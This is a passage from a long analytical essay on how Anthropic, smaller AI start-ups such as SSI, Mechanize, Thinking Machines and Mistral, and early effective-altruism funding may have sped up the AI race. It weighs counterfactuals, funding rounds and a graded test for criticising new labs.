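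Anthropic may have been further ahead in private than in public. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Selected partners had access to a preview from April. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone in June, its lead on the index was only about three weeks.

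If Amodei is right, that level of capability existed months earlier because of Anthropic, but came into general use only weeks earlier. The months matter more to critics who fear what AI companies do with their best models internally, and the weeks matter more to those who worry about misuse by customers. Nobody outside the companies can check Amodei's estimate, because it depends on what OpenAI and Google had internally at the time.

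### The case against Anthropic

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics come from the movement that helped fund and staff it. They argue that its founders sped up AI twice, first by scaling GPT at OpenAI and then by starting a "safety-first" company that competed on capability. In their view, each step shortened the time to AGI so much that no later safety work could make up for it.

The work on GPT is already counted in OpenAI's total, so this section counts only the effect of founding Anthropic. There is little evidence that this effect was large before 2025. Critics point to Claude's ability to read very long documents, its popularity for coding, and an October 2024 release that let Claude operate a computer by itself, but they concede that none of these was a major advance on the state of the art. The computer-using version was a first demonstration of sorts, but it worked poorly. OpenAI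 released its own version, Operator, only three months later, so it must have been well into the work already.

Critics also question whether anyone could make Anthropic stop. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company wrote that AI might prove very hard to control, in which case it would sound the alarm and might push for a halt. It would act as though this were possible until it had enough evidence to the contrary. Critics ask what evidence would trigger the alarm and who would decide. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that the technology could not be controlled. In November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he gave no test for that belief.

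Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was supposed to provide an outside check. Critics complained that it chose Reed Hastings for the board, a Netflix co-founder with no visible record of concern about catastrophic AI risks. They also suspected that an unpublished agreement with investors might prevent the trust's directors from dismissing the chief executive, but they had not seen the agreement. Since the listing, the founders have held a majority of the votes, so other shareholders could not force a halt either, and in practice the decision to stop rests with the founders.

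The critics also accuse Anthropic of lobbying against rules that would have slowed everyone down. Their main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill. Anthropic wanted to remove its provision for acting against a developer before any harm had happened. California's governor vetoed the bill, so the changes had no direct effect on the race. Full support from a leading developer might have made the bill harder to veto, so Anthropic's position may have hurt cooperation, but probably only slightly.

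### Zarkesh's charges

Zarkesh's criticism is harder to dismiss as an outsider's grudge because he still believes that Amodei cares deeply about the world, and he credits Anthropic with good safety research, useful precedents and real sacrifices. But he thinks Anthropic has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, by helping Chinese developers through distillation, and by pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. He worries more that Anthropic's distrust of its rivals and of China has held back cooperation.

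Distillation lets a developer with fewer chips copy some of what a leader's model has learned. Anthropic's own account supports this charge. In *2028*, Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier through talent, loopholes in export controls on chips, and large-scale distillation of American models. It thinks democracies might lead by 12 to 24 months if governments closed the loopholes and stopped the distillation. Amodei put the present lead at rarely more than six to 12 months.

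By those figures, distillation and chip loopholes together may have saved Chinese developers between a few months and a year and a half. Only part of that saving came from distillation, and only some of the distillation used Claude. Without Claude, they could have distilled OpenAI's and Google's models instead, losing something only where Claude was clearly better, perhaps in coding. Anthropic is also campaigning for tighter controls, which gives it a reason to make distillation sound important.

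The charge about recursive self-improvement is plausible but hard to date. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, and it had its own reasons to want one. No public record shows that it chose this goal because of Anthropic. OpenAI has certainly influenced Anthropic too, since Anthropic moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing o1. It seems more likely that both companies would have automated their research anyway and that each has sped the other up.

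According to Zarkesh, Anthropic has a standing reason to think badly of OpenAI. Anthropic justifies being at the frontier partly by saying that it cannot trust others to lead, so if it came to think better of OpenAI, it would find it harder to defend speeding up the race. Employees have a personal reason too, because people who joined to do good don't want to discover that they did harm.

He gives an example of the harm this could do. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its underlying models predict text, which companies usually keep secret. These figures could serve as a shared measure for slowing down. Zarkesh regards publishing them as an act of good faith, though he accepts that the measure is crude and might suit OpenAI. He fears that Anthropic would find respectable objections to any such scheme, and that even its own staff couldn't tell whether the objections came from concern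 for safety or a wish to stay ahead.

This is a prediction about motives, and Zarkesh does not identify an agreement that Anthropic has wrecked. Amodei's September essay proposed common limits among companies in democratic countries, followed by negotiation with authoritarian governments. Anthropic's position on China is less encouraging. The company supports talks on safety but thinks they work best when the United States is far ahead, a condition China has little reason to accept.

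Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left before his stock vested, similarly told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. But he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure might later skip steps in overseeing its models.

Coxon had come from OpenAI, so he could compare the two companies, and he was hardly trying to flatter the one he had just left. But he had spent only four months at Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who had joined in 2023 and led a safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a gloomier letter. He wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (Landymore, *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*). Sharma had seen much more of the company, but he gave no example.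 Neither man described Anthropic cutting a test because a rival was about to launch, which would be the best kind of evidence that the race was making the company less careful.

### Anthropic's defence

Amodei argues that several companies could build powerful AI, so it matters a great deal how each of them does it. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On this view, if Anthropic closed, AGI would arrive at nearly the same time but would be built by people who worried less about it.

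Anthropic also argues that a careful company has to be near the frontier to be useful. It expects some of the worst problems to appear only in very capable models, and some safety methods don't work on small ones. A company with a leading product can also set an example that rivals feel obliged to follow, which Anthropic calls a race to the top. Amodei says he has asked new recruits to explain to the companies they had rejected which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practices afterward.

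Amodei said in 2023 that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration" that followed ChatGPT, and that Google's reaction mattered far more. This is mostly fair, although Anthropic's rumoured chatbot did make OpenAI hurry. Even some people who dislike Anthropic's strategy think it shortens timelines only slightly, because the other labs would race without Anthropic. They note that Anthropic revealed little about reasoning models before OpenAI and DeepSeek did. They worry more that another serious competitor makes OpenAI release things less carefully.

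The weakest part of the defence is the step from arguing for being *near* the frontier to arguing for leading it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that Amodei himself admits a company can run a race to the top from second place. A leader that races towards superintelligence leads others to do the same, even if it also spreads good habits. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) summarises Zarkesh's view that Anthropic's example may have little effect on companies that don't trust it.

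Anthropic could answer that a company can't aim for exactly second place when the leaders are a few weeks apart. A company that tries may end up fourth, with less revenue, fewer chips and nobody listening to it. This answer is reasonable, but it would justify almost any step that keeps a company competitive, and Zarkesh says he saw it used that way.

Anthropic's own argument about China suggests that it added to the race. In *2028*, Anthropic warns that if Chinese labs catch up with American ones, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models faster and with less testing. The argument is good, and it doesn't depend on the rival being Chinese. By the same reasoning, Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI when it caught up with OpenAI. Anthropic can claim to be an exception only if OpenAI expects it to stay careful even when that means losing.

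### A world without Anthropic

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google is another large shareholder. Some defenders of Anthropic say this money would otherwise have funded a less careful start-up. Sceptics doubt that any other start-up would have been worth funding, since Anthropic could compete with OpenAI only because its founders had scaled GPT there. Others reply that a rich newcomer could have hired people with similar experience from the leading labs.

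If Anthropic had never been founded, a different new lab could have taken its place. xAI came close to the frontier within two years without Anthropic's founders, which suggests that money and determination are enough to build such a lab. But xAI exists anyway, so Anthropic's backers would have had to create an additional lab, and it could have failed. Inflection AI had a founder of DeepMind and plenty of money, but it lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024 without reaching the frontier.

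Amazon and Google would more likely have spent much of the money on their own AI, which in Google's case would have meant more chips for Gemini. As with OpenAI's orders, most of the chips that Anthropic uses would otherwise have gone to some other AI company. Anthropic has therefore probably added less to the industry's total computing power than one would expect from its size. But there is little reason to think on this basis that the money would have done more harm elsewhere, since Google was hardly the most reckless of the alternatives.

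Some of this disagreement comes from people imagining different alternatives to what happened. If Anthropic had existed but turned Amazon down, its researchers would still have been working together, with fewer chips. To judge what would have happened if Anthropic had never existed, we also have to decide where those researchers would have gone.

Even without Anthropic, its founders probably would not have stayed at OpenAI for long. Karen Hao reports that several of them, including Amodei, had complained to board members about Sam Altman, who they felt had manipulated them over the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3. She also thinks Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. The timing of their departure was partly due to the scaling laws, which implied that each new model would cost far more than the last. If they had waited, they might never have been able to afford to catch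 up. This makes it less likely that they would have founded the same company a year later, and easier to imagine them scattered among Google, universities and smaller labs.

OpenAI also did well without Anthropic's founders. More than two years after they began to leave, it released GPT-4, which rivals took months to match. OpenAI might have moved somewhat faster had they stayed, but most of what they built at Anthropic still added to the race, except where it duplicated what OpenAI and Google were doing.

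It is doubtful that Anthropic's arrival also brought in other competitors. Critics sometimes blame it for xAI and Inflection, arguing that a second serious start-up made the race look more intense. The release of ChatGPT is a much better explanation for xAI. Suleyman founded Inflection in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but there is no evidence that Anthropic prompted him to.

The remaining dispute is about how much pressure Anthropic put on OpenAI. The rumour of Anthropic's chatbot in November 2022 is the clearest example of such pressure. The clearest counterexample is the "code red" of late 2025, which was a response to Google's Gemini 3 and would presumably have happened without Anthropic. Gan's model suggests that the overall effect is modest. In the version that keeps each lab's hazard fixed, a third lab raises the racing hurdle by only about a tenth, so if Anthropic is the third lab,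 it makes the others slightly less willing to wait.

Anthropic's effect on the race depends heavily on who is in second place, which an average like that doesn't show. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can be careful in proportion to its lead over the runner-up. When Gemini 3 led in November 2025, removing Anthropic would have changed little, because OpenAI and Google were already close. By June 2026, however, OpenAI's best model was about seven points ahead of Google's best public one on Epoch AI's index. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have had a lead worth about six months of progress, instead of being slightly behind Anthropic.

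OpenAI might not have spent those six months on safety. It might also have expected Google to catch up, which Google more or less did by late November, when Gemini 4 Neon was within a few points of the top of Artificial Analysis's index. Even without Anthropic, OpenAI would have had a close rival again by then.

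## Whether smaller labs should be exempt from criticism

Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021, its first year. Critics of the race who judged only frontier developers would have ignored it then, and many ignore similar companies now. The Economist counted 29 "neolabs" (new independent AI research labs) that had started in a two-year period and raised $23 billion between them, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product.

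Few critics openly argue that smaller labs should be exempt from criticism. They probably say little about these labs because there is less to discuss when a company has no famous product. Whether this silence is fair depends on the lab, since some want to build superintelligence themselves and others sell tools to the leading companies.

### What the smaller labs do

Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence (SSI) presents itself as a safety company. On its website, it promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Singh puts its funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, while Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* gives $7 billion. SSI has just over 50 employees. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI had no product or revenue but was worth $32 billion when Nvidia invested in July 2026.

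SSI at first said it would release nothing until it had built superintelligence, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. Some of its investors now seem to want a product sooner. Globes reported that one of them said in August 2026 that a first model would appear by the end of that month, but SSI does not appear to have released one.

Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy co-founded, also started as a safety company but has far less money. It had raised roughly $10 million by 2023, mostly from private investors. It has worked on "Cognitive Emulation", a design that limits what an AI system can do and makes it reason in ways people can follow. Critics within effective altruism doubted this would work. Conjecture still does alignment research and has never had a model near the frontier.

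Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab is one of the companies that raised enormous sums early because their founders had held senior posts at a leading lab. It raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation. It says it wants AI that extends human will and judgement, and it sells a service for customising models. Its annual revenue is above $100 million, according to Cadena 3's *Accel busca liderar una ronda de financiamiento de $1.000 millones*.

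Thinking Machines Lab was in talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. It may raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). Its models are well behind. Inkling 2 Small, announced in November 2026, scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index (The Tribune, *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*). The leader scored 65 later that month.

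Mechanize makes training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and gets a score, rather than competing to build the best model. It began with software engineering, but its long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. It had raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation, according to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026). In August 2026 Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 people and license its technology, Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. Google has since completed the hiring, and Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

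Mistral AI, a French company, is best known for open weights: it publishes the parameters of some of its models for anyone to download and run. It raised €105 million within weeks of starting in 2023, and another €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion. It wants to make advanced AI widely available, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in 2024 that he does not believe in AGI. A strict definition that covers only labs aiming at AGI would therefore exclude Mistral, but it still trains general-purpose models and competes with those labs for chips, staff and customers.

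Other companies entered the race early and then lost much of their staff to larger companies. Inflection AI raised about $1.5 billion to build a personal assistant. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its employees and agreed to pay about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Adept raised about $415 million to build AI that could operate any software a person can, and in June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and many of his colleagues. Inflection now sells AI to businesses, and neither company is a contender to build the most advanced models.

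Such deals are still common. Amazon is taking over the team of the start-up Decart in the same way, according to Newcomer's *VC Funding Keeps Flowing*. Nvidia plans to buy Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #190*.

### The case for leaving them alone

Smaller labs have had almost no direct effect on the frontier. None of the thirteen reasoning models that set a record on Epoch AI's index came from a smaller lab. If Mistral had closed in 2025, the frontier would have reached each level of capability on the same day, or slightly earlier if Mistral's chips and engineers had gone to a leading lab.

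They also put little pressure on the leaders. OpenAI is unlikely to cut a week of safety testing because of a model that is 16 months behind, and Gan's fixed-hazard version suggests that a fourth lab doesn't make the others race harder.

Critics also have limited time, which is a reason to focus on the larger labs. The 29 neolabs together raised less than a quarter of the $107 billion that Anthropic raised through its stock market debut. Anthropic's decisions already matter, while most of the neolabs will probably close or be sold before their policies do.

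The argument for exempting smaller labs is weak because the value of criticism depends on how much it can change. Anthropic has thousands of employees, large contracts and public shareholders. A lab with ten people and no investors might change its plans after one conversation, especially if its founders know and respect the critic. Someone with a month to spend on criticizing Anthropic might still do well to spend an afternoon on a lab like this.

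Smaller labs can also try approaches that the leaders neglect. Sutskever has told associates that he found a "different mountain to climb", according to JNS. If it turns out that today's methods can't be made safe, it would help if somebody had already explored others. Open weights also let university researchers study the inside of a model without asking the company that made it.

However, a lab that takes a different approach stays out of the race only while it is small. When SSI announced Nvidia's investment, it said "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling", and it expects to have ten times as much computing power within a year. A new approach might also be harder to control. Globes reports speculation that SSI's model can update its own parameters while it reads. Some experts think SSI has found a way to do this safely, but a model that keeps learning after release may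 no longer behave as it did in its safety tests.

### The case against exemption

Anthropic shows how quickly a small lab can become a large one. It took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. Five years earlier, it had raised its first $124 million. Thinking Machines, one of the smaller labs, started with 16 times that amount.

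But a new lab now needs more money to get near the frontier than it did in 2021. Anthropic's $124 million that year was about ten times the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run. The leaders now commit hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres, so even SSI's $7 billion or $8 billion may leave it further from the frontier than Anthropic was when it started.

Anthropic is also a hand-picked example, and a critic who treats every new lab as the next Anthropic will usually be wrong. Cohere, Character.AI, Adept, Inflection, Mistral and xAI all started between 2019 and 2023 with experienced founders and plenty of money, but only xAI came close to the frontier.

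Even if each small lab is unlikely to reach the frontier, it can still be likely that at least one of them will. Suppose each of the 29 neolabs has a 3% chance, and that their chances are independent. The probability that at least one gets there is 1 − 0.97^29, or about 59%. On these assumptions, critics who excuse every lab that will probably fail would probably excuse a future frontier developer.

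A smaller lab can speed up the race without getting near the front. Mechanize is the clearest example. Its environments help train other companies' models, so it makes no sense to compare it with those companies on a capability index. Google was prepared to pay $1.5 billion, about 165 times what Mechanize had raised. That price reflects how much Google wants to catch up in coding, and part of any gain will come at its rivals' expense instead of moving the frontier. Other companies also sell environments. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Bespoke Labs raised the money for this work from investors who included insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mechanize's effect on progress was therefore probably much smaller than the price suggests, though not negligible.

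People also move back to the leaders. Mustafa Suleyman left Inflection to run Microsoft's consumer AI business, where he announced a superintelligence team in 2025. SSI's co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta. Lilian Weng and Luke Metz, who helped found Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI, Cadena 3 reports. About a third of Thinking Machines' team has left, some for Meta, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026).

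It isn't clear that this movement speeds up the leaders overall. While Weng and Metz were at Thinking Machines, OpenAI didn't have them. A small lab strengthens the leaders if it trains people who would otherwise have worked outside AI, or if its staff discover something there and take it with them. If it only employs senior researchers for a year before they return, it may slow the leaders down. Mechanize looks more like a lab that strengthens the leaders, and Thinking Machines may have partly slowed them down.

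Secrecy does not fully prevent methods from spreading either. SSI had been training on Google's chips, and Google's parent company is an investor. Nvidia agreed to invest only after SSI gave it "rare access" to unpublished research, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). Nobody has shown that either company passed anything on, but both learn about SSI's plans and have a stake in frontier developers.

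New labs can also make governments take the race more seriously. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Donald Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Later that year, American companies and officials repeatedly cited China's progress as a reason not to slow down. The release was more alarming because DeepSeek was much smaller than OpenAI, which suggested that export controls and higher spending might not be enough to keep American labs ahead.

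Mistral has had an effect on regulation that one would not predict from its test scores. In late 2023, when it was less than a year old, it lobbied against binding rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. France, Germany and Italy then argued for self-regulation. The final law kept some binding rules, and France had its own reasons to want a national champion, so Mistral may not have changed the outcome. But a government that wants to protect a local lab can oppose limits however far the lab is behind the leading ones.

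The last objection to exempting smaller labs is that a norm of criticising only frontier companies may restrain those already racing but does nothing to discourage others from joining. Every frontier developer except Google began as a small AI start-up. If critics wait until a company reaches the frontier, its founders will already have hired hundreds of people, taken investors' money and signed long contracts for chips. They could have changed their minds most easily in the first few months, when the exemption shielded them from criticism.

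### Does one new lab lead to another?

If Anthropic's founding led to xAI and Inflection, as some critics claim, the harm of starting a lab includes part of the harm done by the labs that follow it. But ChatGPT is a better explanation for xAI's founding, and Musk also had his own motive, since he had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders.

Inflection and Adept both started in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't explain their founding. That doesn't make Anthropic the cause, because Inflection's Suleyman and Adept's Luan didn't need it to show them that large language models were promising. GPT-3 had been available since 2020, Luan had been a vice-president at OpenAI, and Suleyman had already co-founded DeepMind.

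A more careful version of the claim is that these companies would have existed but grown more slowly. The timing again favours ChatGPT as the explanation. Adept raised $350 million in March 2023 and Inflection raised $1.3 billion that June, both after Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Anthropic had raised $580 million in April 2022, but most of that came from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. He was a donor to effective altruism with unusual motives, so his investment would have taught an ordinary investor little about how to make money.

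ChatGPT's effect on entry is also easy to overstate. One commenter on *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* wrote that ChatGPT had attracted billions from people who would otherwise never have looked into AI, and mentioned Zhu Song-Chun, a Peking University professor who had just urged China to go all in to beat the United States to AGI. But Zhu had already founded an institute for general AI in Beijing in 2020, so ChatGPT didn't give him the idea, though it may have made officials more willing to listen.

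The claim about Anthropic is more believable for recent labs. By 2025 investors had seen former OpenAI employees build a company worth tens of billions of dollars in four years, which made it easier to believe that Murati or Sutskever could do the same. No investor's records prove this, and OpenAI's own success also gave investors reason to back them. So Anthropic probably deserves little blame for xAI and Inflection, and perhaps a modest share of the blame for the very large funding rounds that came later.

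### Why the ranking depends on the unit

One participant in an online discussion asked others to rate AI labs by their effect on the future per dollar spent, with −100 for the worst lab. The participant noted that this scale may be biased against small labs, because even a lab that spends very little increases the number of labs by one.

To see how large the bias can be, suppose that every lab does two units of harm by entering the race and one more for each $1 billion it spends.

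| Lab | Spending | Harm from entering | Total harm | Harm per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | 2 | 52 | 1.04 |
| B | $2 billion | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | $0.1 billion | 2 | 2.1 | 21 |

The three labs behave in exactly the same way and differ only in size. A does by far the most total harm, but C does about 20 times as much harm per dollar as A. If we count only the harm of adding a competitor, all three are equal.

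The participant suggested pretending that each lab was the same size. If all three spent $10 billion, each would do 12 units of harm, and the bias would disappear. This is a good way to find out which company is more careful, but it doesn't measure how much harm a company actually does, because C does not have $10 billion.

A funder does more harm by creating a lab than by spending the same amount to expand one. An investor who provides the $100 million that brings C into existence causes 2.1 units of harm. Giving $100 million to A, or to C once it exists, adds only 0.1. So the first cheque deserves 21 times as much scrutiny as a later one of the same size, and a critic who looks only at total budgets will miss this difference.

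The result depends on how much harm a lab does by entering the race, which nobody has measured. If one unit is the harm from spending $1 billion, and each lab adds two units by entering, then 29 labs that together spend $23 billion do 81 units of harm, more than A does. They do less than A if entering adds less than about one unit per lab.

Labs also probably differ in how much they add to the race by entering it. A second serious company ends the first one's monopoly, and a third may still change how the first two behave, but a thirtieth hardly makes the race look more real to investors or governments. A lab that never tries to reach the frontier, such as Conjecture, may add almost nothing by existing. The example is therefore a reason to look closely at new labs, but not to treat them all as equally harmful.

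### A graded test

Critics could ask five questions about a smaller lab instead of exempting it. The most important is whether it has a plausible path to the frontier. In practice, this could mean asking whether it could, within two years, train a model less than six months behind the best. That depends on its money, its access to chips and its researchers' track record. If it could, critics should hold it to the same standard as OpenAI and Anthropic, even if it has 50 employees and no product.

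Whether a smaller lab deserves criticism also depends on what it publishes or sells. An open-weight model that is weaker than other free models gives competitors little, while a new training method can help everyone. Thinking Machines deserves some credit because it said it would publish the weights of Inkling 2 Small only after outside safety testing. The same consideration applies to companies like Mechanize, which have no path to the frontier themselves but help others get there.

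A smaller lab's effect on the race also depends on whom it hires. Recruiting capability researchers from a leading lab may slow that lab down. Persuading safety researchers to work on capabilities does harm twice, because it reduces safety work and adds to capabilities work. Bringing many new people into the field also does harm. Job titles are a poor guide, so a critic has to look at what the recruits did before and what they do now.

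A lab should also be able to explain what would make it stop and who could force it to. SSI says it will keep safety ahead of capabilities, but it has announced no test for this and no outside body to apply one. Its original plan to release nothing before superintelligence was clear, but if investors can persuade a company to drop a plan like that, they may also be able to persuade it to drop a safety promise.

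Finally, critics should look at what the lab says in public. A small company loses little by supporting a law that would bind everyone, since it has little power to set the pace. Leahy has campaigned for limits on superintelligence while running Conjecture. Mechanize's founders, by contrast, have argued that full automation is inevitable, which extends the replaceability defence to an entire industry.

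The answers to these questions differ quite a bit among the labs in this section. The questions also apply to Discovery Loop, which former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean is starting with three other prominent Google researchers. The lab plans to begin by automating machine-learning research, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Eyes $1.5B Investment In AI Coding Startup*. This work is the most likely to lead to recursive self-improvement.

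| Lab | Main reason to criticise it | Main reason for leniency | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Ten times the computing power within a year, and no public test for stopping | Publishes almost nothing | High |
| Discovery Loop | Plans to automate AI research first | So new that its founders can still set limits | High |
| Mechanize | Helps leaders train better models | Others sell similar environments | High until the Google deal |
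| Thinking Machines | May soon have several billion dollars more | Far behind, and promises outside tests | Medium |
| Mistral | Lobbied against binding rules | 16 months behind in August 2026 | Medium, mainly for its lobbying |
| Conjecture | Its research could still help build stronger systems | No path to the frontier, and supports limits | Low |

These priorities are judgements, and another critic could reasonably move a lab up or down by one level. They also go out of date quickly. When SSI raised $2 billion in 2025, it had about 20 employees, and a critic might have put it in the middle of the table. Nvidia's investment gave it a much better path to the frontier in a single day. Critics should reassess a lab whenever it raises a large round or gets access to far more chips, without waiting for it to release a model. In Mechanize's case, critics should now direct their questions about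 training environments mostly to Google.

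## Money and people from effective altruism

Effective altruists provided some of the first large funding for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The amount was tiny compared with what the two companies have raised since, but it came early, when funding can make the most difference. People from the movement also joined the companies, and some went on to run them.

### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna fund, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its work on safety and governance. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership. It saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations most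 likely to matter if transformative AI came soon, and wanted a close relationship with one of them.

OpenAI first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art, as Open Philanthropy knew, so the grant probably paid for some capability research.

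Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI didn't need the money from Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant and was really getting an endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. It looked small next to the $1 billion pledged when OpenAI launched, but OpenAI received far less than that. OpenAI later said its nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, so Open Philanthropy may have supplied about a fifth of its donations.

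But OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant. An anonymous commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who seems to have known the people involved, recalled that Sam Altman's attitude was "we'd love to have you. no worries if not." If that is right, OpenAI would have carried on without the grant, perhaps with fewer researchers.

The board seat gave Karnofsky a good deal of formal power, since he was one of only four directors OpenAI listed after Musk left in 2018. The same commenter said that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to show what any one director changed. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined that year and was one of the four directors who fired Altman in November 2023. Altman's quick return suggests that board seats gave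 the foundation less control than it might have hoped.

### Anthropic's first two rounds

Anthropic announced its first funding round, of $124 million, on 28 May 2021 (Anthropic, 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had warned about AI for years, led the round. Other investors included Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (a funder with ties to effective altruism), the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor James McClave, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). The round valued Anthropic at about $461 million, according to a PitchBook figure in NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, so the investors together bought roughly a quarter of the company.

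The amount each of them invested is not public. Tallinn's stake could be worth tens of billions of dollars, depending on how much later rounds diluted it and whether he has sold any shares, as Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* points out. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their $500 million stake into a nonprofit that will reinvest the returns, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). If the nonprofit has kept the stake, it is probably worth several times that now. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, according to the timeline in Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, and the listing valued it at over $1 trillion.

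The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. Anthropic named Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as the lead investor. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, along with McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. FTX put in $500 million, or 86% of the round, and received non-voting shares.

| Date | Company | Main funders linked to effective altruism | Amount |
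|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years |
| May 2021 | Anthropic | Tallinn, Moskovitz, Center for Emerging Risk Research | Part of a $124 million round |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | FTX and its executives, Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research | Most of a $580 million round |

FTX collapsed seven months later, and Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud. Its bankruptcy estate held about 7.8% of Anthropic, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell two-thirds of that stake to 24 buyers for $884 million. The largest buyer, an Abu Dhabi fund, spent $500 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The estate sold the rest later that year, bringing its total proceeds to about $1.3 billion.

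FTX's original $500 million gave Anthropic money to spend on chips, but the later sale of FTX's stake did not, because the buyers' money went to the estate for FTX's creditors. Critics who list the sale as a further investment in Anthropic are mistaken, since the stake only changed owners.

It is debatable whether FTX's money counts as the movement's. Bankman-Fried had gone into finance partly because William MacAskill, the philosopher whose argument about replaceability came up earlier, suggested to him when he was a student that he could earn money to give away. Without effective altruism, he would have had much less reason to put half a billion dollars into a safety-minded start-up of about 40 people. But he also used money that belonged to FTX's customers, which hardly anyone in the movement knew. It seems fair to call the movement one cause of the investment but to blame it much less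 than Bankman-Fried.

The two rounds came to $704 million. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so the two rounds supplied only 0.5% of the total. But for most of Anthropic's first two years, they were nearly all the money it had.

### How much a funder adds

Additionality is the part of a donor's or worker's contribution that others would not have supplied. For an investment, it depends on how much longer the company would have taken to raise the money elsewhere and how much that delay would have slowed the whole field.

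Suppose an investor leads a new lab's first round. If the investor had declined, there was an 80% chance that others would have filled the round three months later, and a 20% chance that the company would have started a year later. The expected delay is:

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.8 months

That is the delay to one company. Other companies would have kept working, so suppose the field as a whole would have been delayed by a tenth as much. In that case, the investor brought AI forward by 0.48 months, or about two weeks.

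Half of the 4.8 months comes from the unlikely case. The next table changes the two assumptions that matter most.

| Chance of a year's delay | Months of acceleration if a tenth passes to the field | If a third passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 2.5 |

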